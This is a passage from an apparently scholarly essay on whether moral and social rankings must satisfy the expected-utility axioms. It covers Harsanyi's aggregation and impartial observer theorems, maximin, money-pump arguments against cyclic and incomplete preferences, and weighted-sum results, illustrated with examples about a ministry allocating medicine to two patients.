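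Sen's reply defeats the argument as it stands, but someone who accepts independence in private life because only one possible outcome will occur has the same reason to accept it when other people are affected. To treat the two cases differently, a critic needs a consideration that arises only when there are several people, such as fairness.

Harsanyi also thought that egalitarians who found utilitarianism too indifferent to inequality should reject his requirement that social preferences depend only on individual ones, rather than the rationality axioms. He is right that they can do this, as the ministry that ranks prospects by the expected welfare of the worst-off patient shows. Harsanyi added that such a view would often put equality ahead of humanity, since it sometimes denies people a prospect that all of them prefer.

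Another worry is that people should be more cautious when they are responsible for others than when they choose for themselves. Many people think a trustee who gambles with her own money should still invest a child's money safely. Suppose the ministry can give Ada and Ben a welfare of 4 each for certain, or a gamble with an even chance of 10 each or 0 each. Both patients judge prospects by expected welfare, so they prefer the gamble. A cautious ministry might instead rank prospects by the expected square root of total welfare. This is 2.83 for the certain option and 2.24 for the gamble, so the ministry would choose the certain option.

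This ministry satisfies all the VNM axioms, because it maximises the expected value of a function of outcomes. It violates the ex ante Pareto principle, so Harsanyi's aggregation theorem does not apply to it. If the theorem applied, the ministry could not be more cautious than two patients who share the same attitude to risk and the same fate. The example is therefore an objection to combining the axioms with the Pareto principle. Caution conflicts with independence only if it resembles the caution in Allais's example, where a guarantee has value beyond that of the outcomes it guarantees. A minister might think that guarantees matter in this way only when other people's lives are at stake.

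The strength of the worry also depends on what the minister knows. A trustee has reason to be careful with a child's money partly because nobody can tell which risks the child will later be glad to have taken. If Ada and Ben both understand the gamble and ask for it, refusing it looks more like paternalism than responsibility.

Ma and Safra (2016), in *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence*, reject Harsanyi's whole method. They argue that the postulates for social decisions should come from social norms such as fairness and equity, not from the behaviour of individuals. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, had earlier proposed a postulate that fits this description. If two lotteries are equally good, swapping their probabilities in a mixture does not change how good the mixture is. For example, a two-thirds chance of the first lottery and a one-third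 chance of the second is exactly as good as the reverse. Otherwise, they reason, the ranking would favour one set of people after judging that the competing claims balance. This condition is weaker than independence, so a ministry can follow a demanding rule about risk without following Harsanyi's.

Harsanyi hoped that people who disagree about justice could at least agree about rational choice, and then reason from there to a conclusion about justice. If the postulates are taken from social norms instead, they may already include a view about fairness, and people who reject that view have no reason to accept conclusions that depend on it.

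### Choosing with an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had published another argument in 1953, and the economist William Vickrey had proposed a similar idea in 1945. They imagined someone who must choose between societies without knowing which place in them they will occupy. In Harsanyi's version, as Heath (1988) describes it, this person has an equal chance of taking anyone's place and must judge each place by the feelings and attitudes of the person who occupies it. If a moral judgement is a choice of this kind, it is an individual choice under risk. Whatever reasons an individual has to satisfy the axioms then apply directly, without our having to ask whether society has preferences.

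The observer faces two lotteries at once. The identity lottery gives a probability αᵢ of being person i. The outcome lottery ℓ is the policy, with its usual risks. The impartial observer theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of outcome lotteries satisfies the VNM axioms.
- The observer's ranking of combinations of an identity lottery and an outcome lottery satisfies them too.
- An observer who is certain to be person i ranks outcome lotteries exactly as person i does. Harsanyi called this the acceptance principle.

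The observer must then rank the combinations by

V(α, ℓ) = α₁U₁(ℓ) + … + αₙUₙ(ℓ),

where Uᵢ(ℓ) is person i's expected utility from the policy. If the observer is equally likely to be anyone, this is the average of everyone's expected utility.

In the proof, an even chance of being Ada or Ben under some policy is a mixture of two prospects, being Ada under that policy and being Ben under it. Since the observer satisfies the VNM axioms, the value of the mixture is the average of the two values. The value of being Ada is an expected utility, and by the acceptance principle it orders policies as Ada does, so it must be one of her VNM utility functions. Likewise, the value of being Ben must be one of his.

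Unlike the aggregation theorem, Harsanyi's impartial observer theorem requires comparisons between people, because the observer has to judge whether being Ada in one outcome is better than being Ben in another. These comparisons determine the scales of people's utilities. Sen and Weymark also object to this theorem, because the observer averages VNM utility, which is not necessarily welfare. Greaves defends both theorems against their objection.

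Rawls argued that his choosers should protect the worst position, a rule known as maximin, instead of assuming they have an equal chance of ending up in each position. His reasons were that they have no evidence about their chances, that the choice will bind them and their descendants for good, and that some of the possible results would be intolerable. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, replied that the rule leads to absurd decisions. Someone in New York who followed it would turn down a far better job in Chicago because the plane might crash on the way.

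The example counts against maximin as a general rule for risky choices, but Rawls recommended it only for exceptional ones. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to the continuity axiom, which implies that we should accept a small enough chance of an intolerable life in exchange for a better ordinary life. According to Daskal, the most natural course for a follower of Rawls is to reject it.

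An example from *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* shows that an observer can use equal probabilities, accept independence and still be close to Rawls. The observer prefers whichever prospect has the lower probability of the worst welfare level. If these probabilities are equal, the observer compares the probabilities of the next level up, and so on. Applied to distributions of welfare, this rule puts the worst-off person first and uses the next worst-off to break ties. It is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence, because mixing two prospects with the same third prospect does not change the lowest level at which they differ, or which of them has the lower probability there. Continuity is the only axiom it violates, so a follower of Rawls could adopt this rule and keep the others.

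Daskal argues that rejecting continuity still does not justify Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Absolute priority seems most plausible when the worst position is slavery or starvation, but the difference principle applies even where the worst-off are comfortable. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) offers a limited defence of maximin by explaining why people's intuitions lean towards it in situations with a potential for conflict and cooperation. Planning for the worst makes sense against an opponent who gains from our losses, but nobody in Harsanyi's thought experiment is trying to give the observer a bad position.

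Another problem is that observers may have different attitudes to risk. Suppose again that Ben is more cautious than Ada, so that an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth a certain 5 to her but only a certain 3 to him. Each imagines having an equal chance of being either patient, and compares a distribution in which both patients get 4 with one in which one gets 10 and the other gets 0. If they rely on their own attitudes to risk, Ada chooses the unequal distribution and Ben chooses the equal one, so they make opposite moral judgements even though both satisfy every axiom.

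The acceptance principle would prevent this by making observers adopt the attitudes of whoever they imagine being. But it then conflicts with impartiality, much as the premises of the aggregation theorem do. If being Ada at 10 is just as good as being Ben at 10, and the same is true at 0, then the gamble is equally good whichever of them one is, so being Ada at 5 is exactly as good as being Ben at 3.

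An observer who thinks that a person at 5 is better off than a person at 3 cannot accept this. Harsanyi argued in 1977 that fully rational people would all agree on how to rank "extended alternatives", which describe a person's circumstances together with his or her tastes and attitudes. If Ben is cautious because of his upbringing, we can include the upbringing in the description of being Ben. Broome objected that this confuses the cause of a preference with its object. Ada can include Ben's upbringing in what she ranks, but her ranking still depends on her own upbringing. Without an argument that observers would agree, the observer theorem supports the axioms for each person's moral judgements but leaves open whether there is a single moral ranking for the axioms to apply to.

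It is also unclear why a moral judgement should be a gamble on one's own identity. If an observer would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the patient who goes untreated, that shows the risk was worth taking for someone in the observer's position, but that patient was never in that position.

### Lotteries over identities and lotteries over outcomes

Harsanyi's observer treats being born as Ada in the same way as winning a coin toss. Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii, Ben Polak and Zvi Safra proposed in 2010 to separate the two. As Ma and Safra describe the proposal, the observer ranks policies by

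V(α, ℓ) = α₁φ₁(U₁(ℓ)) + … + αₙφₙ(Uₙ(ℓ)).

The observer applies a further function φᵢ to each person's expected utility before averaging. If these functions rise more and more slowly, as the square root does, the observer is more cautious about identities than Ada and Ben are about outcomes. The following table uses the square root for one course of medicine, which the ministry can split, give to Ada, or allocate by tossing a coin.

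| Policy | Ada's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Harsanyi's observer | Observer using square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to Ada | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Toss a coin for it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Split it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The square-root observer ranks the toss above the split, as both patients do, and the split above giving the medicine to Ada outright. The observer satisfies independence for identity lotteries but not for outcome lotteries, because the observer considers giving the medicine to Ada as good as giving it to Ben but a toss between them better than either.

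Harsanyi would have objected that the distinction is arbitrary. An observer with an equal chance of being either patient has an even chance of 10 or 0 if everything goes to Ada. Ada herself has the same chances if a coin toss decides who gets everything. In his reply to Diamond, Harsanyi suggested that "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being each individual, so a further lottery would add nothing. But the coin toss is an event in Ben's life that he might really have won, whereas the lottery of identities is imaginary and never gave him a chance of being Ada.

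This answer affects the argument from the impartial observer. An observer who cares only about his or her own prospects has no reason to prefer one source of risk to another. An observer who prefers real chances to imaginary ones does so because real chances are fairer to Ada and Ben. This is not an ordinary self-interested choice, so the axioms of self-interested choice do not automatically apply to the observer's judgement.

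Ma and Safra prove that the distinction matters even if we do not assume independence for anyone. They assume that the observer's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that it improves when better positions become more likely. They add four conditions:

- Impartiality: it makes no difference which of two people one is if they have the same preferences and face the same prospects. Everyone's best outcome is equally good, and everyone's worst outcome is equally bad.
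- Strong acceptance: if two policies differ only in what one person faces, and the observer has some chance of being that person, the observer ranks the policies as that person does.
- Convexity: if two people disagree about which of two policies is better, choosing between the policies by lottery is at least as good as the worse one.
- Source indifference: if each position in an identity lottery is as good as the corresponding one in an outcome lottery, then equal chances of the first set are as good as equal chances of the second.

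Given impartiality, the other three conditions hold if and only if every individual satisfies independence and the observer is a utilitarian. Convexity is supposed to express fairness, so Ma and Safra derive Harsanyi's conclusion from social norms.

In the case of the two patients, source indifference implies that an equal chance of being either patient while Ada gets the medicine is as good as being Ada and facing the toss. By the same reasoning, that chance is also as good as being Ben and facing the toss. Facing the toss is therefore equally good whichever patient one is, and an equal chance of being either patient and facing the toss is just as good. So the toss is exactly as good as giving the medicine to Ada.

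Convexity is also needed. One of Ma and Safra's counterexamples has five people and an observer who disregards the worst-placed fifth. Under each of two policies, one person gets 0 and four get 1, so the observer values both policies at 1. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets the 0, both are worse placed than the other three, and the observer can disregard only one of them. The value falls to 29/32. This observer would rather sacrifice one person outright than spread the risk over two, which convexity forbids.

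However, convexity allows the observer to be indifferent to a fair lottery, while Diamond thought the lottery could be better. The theorem does not count against Diamond's view, because it assumes source indifference, which rules that view out. As Ma and Safra themselves conclude, anyone who always strictly prefers fair procedures must value real chances above accidents of birth, as Grant and colleagues' observer does.

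### How society inherits the axioms

The theorem in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* needs no observer. It starts from an individual ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a lottery over welfare levels for one person. The same ranking applies to everyone, so a prospect is as good for Ada as it would be for Ben. Three conditions connect this ranking with the social one:

- Anteriority: if each person has the same prospect under two policies, the policies are equally good.
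- Reduction to Prospects: if two policies each guarantee that everyone ends up at the same level as everyone else, the social ranking of the policies agrees with the individual ranking of the prospects they offer.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a policy is a mixture of two lotteries, exchanging people's places within one of those lotteries makes the policy neither better nor worse.

For any transitive individual ranking, exactly one transitive social ranking meets all three conditions. To compare two policies in this social ranking, we average everyone's prospects under each policy and see which average prospect is higher in the individual ranking.

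Suppose a policy gives Ada an 80 per cent chance of 10 and a 20 per cent chance of 0, and gives Ben 4 for certain. The average of their prospects is a 40 per cent chance of 10, a 50 per cent chance of 4 and a 10 per cent chance of 0. The policy is better than giving each of them 5 for certain if and only if this average prospect is better for one person than getting 5 for certain.

The proof generalises the earlier argument that giving Ada 10 and Ben 0 ranks the same way as one person's gamble on 10 or 0. Two-Stage Anonymity lets us mix the policy equally with the version in which the patients swap places, so that each faces the average prospect. Anteriority then lets us replace this mixture with a policy under which they always get the same result as each other, and Reduction to Prospects lets us compare such policies by the individual ranking.

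The axioms pass from individuals to society because averaging preserves mixtures. If a lottery leads to policy X with probability p and otherwise to policy Z, its average prospect is the same mixture of the average prospects of X and Z. Each axiom then carries over:

- Completeness: if the individual ranking compares every pair of prospects, it compares the average prospects of every pair of policies.
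- Independence: mixing two policies with a third mixes their average prospects with that of the third in the same proportion. If this cannot reverse the order of the prospects, it cannot reverse the order of the policies.
- Continuity: if a small enough chance of a much worse prospect leaves the individual ranking unchanged, the same chance of a policy with that average prospect leaves the social ranking unchanged.

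Harsanyi had to assume that society satisfies the axioms, but here that follows from individuals satisfying them. Anyone who accepts independence for individuals but not for society must therefore reject one of the three conditions. Diamond would reject Two-Stage Anonymity, because it implies that giving the medicine to Ada is as good as tossing a coin for it. Someone who thinks it matters whether the patients share the same fate would reject Anteriority. A minister who thinks we should be more cautious for others than for ourselves would reject Reduction to Prospects.

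The argument does better than Harsanyi's appeal to responsibility because none of its conditions is independence restated in other terms. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas base Two-Stage Anonymity on the idea that two policies are equally good if they give the same probability to every pattern of welfare, regardless of which person has which level of welfare. Someone can accept this idea without having a view about independence.

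For the same reason, the theorem cannot show that the axioms are correct. It assumes that the individual ranking is transitive but places no other restriction on it. If the individual ranking violates an axiom, so does the social ranking, because policies under which everyone shares the same fate must be ranked in the same way as the corresponding individual prospects. A theory can therefore meet all three conditions and still violate completeness, continuity and independence for both individuals and society.

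For example, someone unsure how cautious to be might call one prospect better than another only if it has both higher expected welfare and a higher expected square root of welfare. An even chance of 10 or 0 beats a certain 4 on the first measure (5 to 4) but loses on the second (1.58 to 2), so neither prospect is better, and they are not equally good. The ministry then cannot rank a distribution that gives one person 10 and another 0 against one that gives each of them 4.

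Individuals may also have practical reasons to violate independence. Epstein and Segal point out that the axioms generally fail if people have to make decisions before a lottery is over, as they do when a military draft is not held at birth. Suppose a recruit is indifferent between a posting in the Arctic and one in the desert, but must pack before learning which it will be. An even chance of each is worse than getting either posting for certain, because the recruit may bring the wrong clothes. We can restore independence by treating "the Arctic in summer clothes" as a separate outcome, but the axiom then applies only to outcomes described in much more detail.

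Rejecting independence has a drawback under the three conditions. Suppose the individual ranking gives extra weight to the worst results, as follows. A prospect's value is its lowest possible level, plus each further step up multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that far. An even chance of 9 or 0 then has a value of 0 + (½)² × 9 = 2.25, so a certain 3 is better for Ada than the gamble. Suppose also that Ben has 10 in either case.

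| Policy | Average prospect | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ada has 3 for certain | Half 3, half 10 | 3 + (½)² × 7 = 4.75 |
| Ada has an even chance of 9 or 0 | A quarter 0, a quarter 9, half 10 | 0 + (¾)² × 9 + (½)² × 1 = 5.31 |

The social ranking places the gamble higher, although the gamble is worse for Ada and makes no difference to Ben. This violates the strict Pareto principle. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas prove that for social rankings of this kind, independence is nearly equivalent to a strong form of that principle. So utilitarians who are undecided about Allais's example have a reason to accept independence if they think we should never overrule Ada in a case like this.

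The argument also depends on what the individual ranking represents. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas allow it to express objective facts about what is good for people, the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and rational, the judgement of a single planner, or a social consensus. According to the best experimental evidence, people's actual attitudes give extra weight to the best results as well as the worst. A large society that inherited these attitudes would sometimes favour taking from the fairly well-off to give to people who are better off still. To avoid this odd result, most defenders of inheritance would want an idealised ranking, and they need a separate argument that it satisfies the axioms.

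### Weighted sums without axioms for society

*A fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013), a LessWrong post restating a result of Stuart Armstrong's, derives a weighted sum without assuming that the aggregate satisfies the VNM axioms. The theorem concerns a set of policies and functions V₁, …, Vₙ that measure how well each policy does by different values. These could be one person's conflicting aims or the expected utilities of different people. Its only condition is that for any two policies and any probability p, some policy scores p times the first policy's score plus 1 − p times the second's on every measure. This condition holds if policies can be chosen at random and the scores are expected values.

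A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on another. Every Pareto optimal policy maximises c₁V₁ + … + cₙVₙ for some weights that are not negative and not all zero. The possible combinations of scores form a region without dents, so we can draw a straight line, or a plane in higher dimensions, through any point on its outer edge with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the weights.

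This does not yet imply that a ministry should have a ranking that satisfies the axioms. Suppose it divides a drug between two patients, where the whole supply is worth 10 to either patient and a share is worth proportionally less. The Pareto optimal results all lie on the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Every division that uses up the supply, including the equal one, maximises the sum with equal weights. The ministry can therefore strictly prefer (5, 5) to the other divisions without contradicting the theorem.

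A participant in the discussion raised the further difficulty that the weights may change with the options. Suppose the ministry follows a rule from bargaining theory and maximises the product of the two patients' gains. With the first supply it chooses (5, 5), which requires equal weights. With a different drug, worth 10 to Ada and 5 to Ben, it again divides the supply equally. This gives (5, 2.5), which maximises a weighted sum only if Ben has twice Ada's weight. Both choices are Pareto optimal, but no single pair of weights is consistent with both.

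Nisan answered that we should apply the theorem to plans made before we know which options will arise. If the two drugs are equally likely, the product rule gives Ada an expected 5 and Ben 3.75. The ministry could instead plan to give Ada 2 and Ben 8 if the first drug arrives, and to give Ada everything if the second does. This plan raises Ada's expectation to 6 and Ben's to 4, so both do better in expectation when the ministry uses the same weights in both cases.

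The answer depends on when the ministry has to justify its choice. Once the second drug has arrived, the plan leaves Ben with nothing, and his compensation was a larger share of a drug that never came. Wei Dai and others also pointed out that the ministry's beliefs affect which plans improve on its present one. If the ministry had thought the second drug almost certain to arrive, the same plan would have given Ben an expectation close to 0, compared with about 2.5 under the product rule, and he would have had good reason to refuse the plan.

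## Whether an inconsistent moral theory is defective

A moral theory can violate the axioms and reject every premise that would imply them. Critics may call such a theory inconsistent, which can mean that it gives contradictory verdicts, that it makes demands nobody can fully meet, or that its ranking violates an axiom. Only the first of these is a defect on logical grounds alone.

A theory gives contradictory verdicts if it implies that an act is right and also that it is not. Suppose that, according to a theory, an act is right whenever it produces the most welfare, and lying is never right. A lie that produces the most welfare would then be both right and not right. That is impossible, so at least one part of the theory is false.

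Moral dilemmas are different. Suppose the ministry has promised its last course of medicine to Ada and, through a clerk's mistake, to Ben as well. A theory on which every promise binds implies that the ministry ought to give the medicine to Ada and that it ought to give it to Ben. Neither claim is the negation of the other. To derive a contradiction, we need two further principles:

1. The ministry ought to give the full course to Ada, and it ought to give the full course to Ben.
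2. If someone ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. Philosophers call this agglomeration.
3. If someone ought to do something, they can do it.
4. So the ministry can give the full course to both patients, which is false.

Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration in the 1960s, and others have rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can". In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that rules are consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances. Her example is a simple card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but with a lucky deal the players could finish without a conflict. In the same way, a ministry with a better register of its promises could keep them all. Marcus thought dilemmas give us a reason to arrange our lives and institutions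 so that such conflicts are rarer.

Her reply shows that a theory with dilemmas need not contradict itself. But it does not settle what the ministry should do with the medicine, so a critic can still complain that the theory fails to guide people when they most need guidance.

A ranking can break an axiom without being contradictory. "X is better than Y", "Y is better than Z" and "Z is better than X" are three separate claims, and they conflict only if we add that "better than" is transitive. A theory can also leave two options unranked, or give one value absolute priority, without contradicting itself. Anyone who calls such a theory defective therefore needs to argue for the axiom it breaks.

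### Spectrum cases and the meaning of "better than"

In the 1990s, the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argued that "better than" is not transitive. Their main examples, known as spectrum cases, connect two very different outcomes by many small steps. Suppose a person will suffer agony for a year. Compare this with a pain that is very slightly milder but lasts ten years, then with one that is slightly milder again and lasts a hundred, and so on until the pain is no worse than a mild headache but lasts for an unimaginable time. Three judgements seem plausible:

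- A pain that is slightly milder but lasts ten times as long is worse.
- A finite number of such steps leads from agony to a mild headache.
- A year of agony is worse than a mild headache of any length.

If "worse than" is transitive, the first two judgements imply that the endless headache is worse than the year of agony, which contradicts the third. Rachels and Temkin would rather give up transitivity than any of the three judgements. Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a great deal when comparing two pains of similar intensity, but hardly at all when comparing agony with a headache. On this view, how good an outcome is can depend on what it is compared with.

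A utilitarian who adds up pain over time will reject the third judgement and say that our intuitions are unreliable about periods far longer than a human life. It is also possible to keep the third judgement and reject the first. For instance, let the badness of a pain be its intensity multiplied by t/(t + 1), where t is its length in years:

| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
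| 99 | 10 | 90 |
| 98 | 100 | 97.03 |
| 97 | 1,000 | 96.90 |

A headache with an intensity of 5 never reaches a badness of 5, however long it lasts, so the year of agony is always worse. The ranking is transitive because it compares numbers. But it implies that the third step already makes things slightly better, since a thousand years of pain at 97 ranks as less bad than a hundred years at 98. Many people find this hard to believe. Spectrum cases have force because every transitive ranking conflicts with some judgement that looks secure when we consider it alone.

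In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome argued that transitivity is part of the meaning of comparatives. If Ada is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cleo, then Ada is taller than Cleo, and we know this without measuring anyone. Broome thought the same holds for every comparative, including "better than". If he is right, a theory with a cyclic ranking contradicts itself, and at least one judgement in each spectrum case must be mistaken.

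Not every relation that sounds like a comparative is transitive. By the shorter route, Tokyo is east of London, Los Angeles is east of Tokyo, and London is east of Los Angeles. Broome's supporters can answer that a person has a height, but a place does not have an amount of easternness. The dispute is then about whether outcomes have amounts of goodness, which Temkin denies. Temkin could also give up the word "better" and say that we have more reason to choose each outcome in the cycle than the next. Broome's claim about meaning would not apply to this version, so critics would need a different objection.

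### A money pump at Ben's expense

The usual objection is that someone with cyclic preferences can be led to give something up and get nothing in return. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) develops this objection in detail for individual preferences. The loss can be of anything the agent cares about, including, for a moral agent, somebody's welfare.

Suppose a hospital official follows a theory with a cyclic ranking of three treatment regimes. Short causes a brief agony, Long causes a mild pain for a very long time, and Middle lies between them. The theory ranks Short above Middle, Middle above Long, and Long above Short. Every change of regime takes a nurse away from Ben, a patient in another ward, and costs him one unit of welfare. The theory counts this as a loss, but it treats the differences between the regimes as important enough to outweigh a few units.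 The ward starts with Short, and the official accepts each change that the theory ranks as an improvement:

| Change | New regime | Ben's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Short | 0 |
| First | Long | 1 |
| Second | Middle | 2 |
| Third | Short | 3 |

The ward ends with the regime it had at the start, and Ben has lost three units. Thirty rounds would cost him ninety.

The economist Peter Fishburn, quoted in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt 2017), complained that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to preferences that are not transitive. Someone with cyclic preferences could say that each payment bought an improvement and that the total is nothing to regret. This reply is harder to make on Ben's behalf. We can compare the end with the beginning without assuming transitivity, because the only difference is that Ben is worse off. The loss also falls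 on Ben, not the official. A person who wastes her own money may not mind, but Ben can ask what his three units were for, and nobody gained from his loss.

The official can avoid this particular loss by looking ahead. Suppose the official knows that there will be exactly three offers and that Short would replace Middle at the last one. Accepting the second offer would then lead back to Short, with Ben three units worse off, while refusing it would leave Long in place. The theory ranks Long higher, so the official refuses the second offer. Accepting only the first offer leads to Long, which the theory ranks above Short even after Ben's loss of one unit.

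*Money-Pump Arguments* therefore uses a different series of offers, the Upfront Money Pump, which works against people who look ahead. In the hospital version, changing the regime is free, but Ben loses one unit if the review is closed early. The ward again starts with Short.

| Day | If the official accepts | If the official refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Short stays, and Ben loses 1 | The review continues |
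| Tuesday | Middle replaces Short | The review continues |
| Wednesday | Long replaces Short | Short stays |

The official would choose Long over Short on Wednesday and, knowing this, would choose Middle over Long on Tuesday. Monday's choice is therefore between Middle and keeping Short with a loss of one unit to Ben. The theory ranks Short higher even with that loss, so the official closes the review. The ward keeps Short, but Ben loses a unit that he would have kept if the official had refused all three offers.

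This kind of reasoning usually has the weakness of assuming that people would still trust their own rationality after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this weakness by using a problem in which the recommended choice ends the series of choices at once, so the official who closes the review on Monday never reaches a point that only a mistake could lead to.

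The official could decide on Monday to refuse every offer, and keep to that plan. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that such a resolute person cannot be exploited, but denies that rationality requires people to be resolute. Gustafsson goes further and argues that keeping to the plan would be irrational. By Wednesday the chance to close the review is gone and Ben is safe whatever happens, so the only remaining question is whether the ward should have Short or Long. To keep to the plan, the official would have to choose the regime that the theory ranks lower. If the official instead revises the ranking to put Short on top, the cycle disappears, which is what the critic wanted.

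A moral theory has a better answer here than a private individual does. Gustafsson's argument relies on the idea that having made a plan gives no reason to follow it now. That is plausible for plans about one's own coffee, but many moral theories hold that the past matters, especially when someone has made a promise. If the official promised Ben on Monday to refuse all the offers, the promise may be a good reason to keep Short on Wednesday. This defence is limited, though. The patients in the ward never agreed to the promise, and it would leave them with the worse regime. The defence also protects Ben only if there was such a promise, and the cycle is just as dangerous without one.

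Brandl and Brandt offer a different solution when options can be mixed. They assume that preferences are continuous and convex, which roughly means that mixing options does not produce sudden reversals. Some mixture is then always unbeaten, even if the preferences are cyclic. If the three regimes beat one another equally strongly, an equal mixture of all three ties with each of them. Brandl and Brandt conclude that there is little justification for demanding transitivity, and that the money pump succeeds only because it offers the options piecemeal. Their solution works well for a budget, where each project can get a share, but less well for the ward if mixing means drawing lots, because once the draw has selected Short, the official will again rank Long above it.

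The money pump also depends on an assumption that Marcus's reply to dilemmas calls into question. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force someone to act irrationally in a single possible situation, however unlikely, because whether a person is rational should not depend on luck. Marcus counts rules as consistent if people can obey them all in at least one possible situation. The two standards do not conflict, since Marcus's concerns logic and Gustafsson's concerns reasonable conduct. But a theorist who tolerates dilemmas as the result of bad luck may tolerate Wednesday's offer for the same reason.

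The argument is therefore strongest against a theory that requires its followers to choose the better option every time. Such a theory produces a dilemma even without an exploiter. If all three regimes are available at once, each is worse than another, so the official cannot obey. The theory could instead rule out an option only if some alternative beats both that option and everything that option beats. This rule would permit all three regimes but never Short at a cost to Ben, because Short at no cost beats both that option and everything it beats. However, the official would still close the review on Monday, since Short at no cost is no longer available by then.

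### Options that a theory leaves unranked

Suppose a ministry can fund either a hospice or a school, and a moral theory ranks neither above the other. The theory might count them as equally good, or it might leave them unranked. If it counts them as equally good, then even a slight improvement to the hospice, such as one more unit of welfare for one person, should make the hospice the better choice. If the theory still ranks neither higher after the improvement, it leaves the original options unranked and so violates completeness.

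A moral theory may leave the ministry's two projects unranked because it includes several values and has no rate of exchange between comfort for the dying and education for the young. It may also cover only part of morality. A theory of justice, for instance, may forbid some policies and leave the rest to a vote. The gap adds no false claim to the theory in either case, and the ministry can still act by choosing either project. The theory may settle less than we hoped, but ranking the projects arbitrarily would not improve it.

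Incomplete preferences are also open to a money pump. In its simple form, the ministry starts with the hospice, switches to the school, and then switches back to a version of the hospice that leaves Ben one unit worse off than the original. The theory permits both switches because each is between unranked options, but together they make Ben worse off for no benefit. A ministry that looks ahead can avoid this by refusing the first switch, which cannot lead to anything better than the hospice and might lead to something worse.

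*Money-Pump Arguments* turns this very caution against the ministry with a longer series of offers. If the ministry refuses them all, it has the hospice at no cost to anyone:

| Offer | If the ministry accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hospice, and Ben loses 1 |
| 2 | Hospice, and Ben loses 2 |
| 3 | School, at no cost |
| 4 | School, and Ben loses 1 |

Suppose losses of this size never settle the comparison between the hospice and the school. At the fourth offer, the ministry might choose either the school with a loss or the hospice without one. A cautious ministry therefore accepts the third offer, since waiting might lead to the school with a loss and cannot lead to anything better than the school without one. At the second offer, it might choose either the hospice with a loss of 2 or the school that it expects to get by refusing. So at the first offer, the cautious ministry takes the hospice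 with a loss of 1, although it could have had the hospice without a loss.

This argument is easier to resist than the one against cycles. The ministry can decide at the start to refuse every offer and keep to that decision unless it comes to prefer something else. At the fourth offer, this means choosing the hospice over a school that is not better. Unlike the hospital official, the ministry never has to choose an option that the theory ranks lower. Gustafsson accepts that a requirement to follow such plans would block the argument, but replies that it is hard to see why abandoning the plan would be irrational when neither option is better. A moral theory can still include the requirement, on the ground that it protects people like Ben from being made worse off by the ministry's indecision.

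A version of Harsanyi's theorem, which turned unanimous preferences into a weighted sum, does not need completeness. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) drop the axiom for both individuals and society and keep the others, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. They drop it because people sometimes cannot decide between options, and because an outside observer may know only part of their preferences even when they can.

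In Danan and colleagues' model, each person has a set of utility functions instead of one. The person finds one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as great on every function in the set. If the functions order two lotteries differently, the person does not rank them. The social ranking has the same form. Danan and colleagues assume that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society. They prove, given a technical condition, that every social utility function must then be a weighted sum of individual ones, with one function from each person's set and no negative weights.

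The result also suits a ministry that does not know how to compare people. Suppose Ada and Ben each have complete preferences, but the ministry can say only that Ada's weight should be between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to Ben. It compares policies that give the two of them these utilities:

| Policy | Ada | Ben | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 10 | 2 | 5.2 to 6.8 |
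| R | 9 | 1 | 4.2 to 5.8 |

Q is better than P for every permitted weight, so the ministry ranks Q above P. R is better than P for some weights and worse for others, so the ministry does not rank those two against each other. The theorem about weighted sums does not determine how to compare Ada's utility with Ben's, so this incomplete ranking may be more honest than a complete one based on a weight that nobody can justify.

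However, the theorem also allows society's ranking to be far more complete than its members' rankings. Suppose Ada and Ben are torn between a longer life with pain and a shorter one without, because each has one utility function that favours length and another that favours comfort. The ministry can discard the second function for both of them and declare the longer life better. This violates no unanimous preference, because neither patient prefers one life to the other.

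Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a principle that forbids this. If nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, society must not rank it at least as good either. Neither patient can rank the longer life against the shorter one, so the ministry must leave them unranked too. The principle also applies when only some people are undecided. If Ada prefers the vaccine to the quarantine and Ben cannot compare them, nobody finds the quarantine at least as good as the vaccine, so the ministry must not rank it that way.

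Kurata and Nakamura assume that there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way under all of their utility functions. They prove that their principle holds if and only if every combination of individual functions, one from each person, has a weighted sum among the social functions, so the ministry can no longer discard any combination. If the ministry also follows the ordinary Pareto principle, and everyone has the same set of utility functions, it must have that set too. A theory that leaves options unranked can therefore be as strict as Harsanyi's about respecting people, and in these cases it is stricter, because it requires respecting their doubts too.

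### Absolute prohibitions under risk

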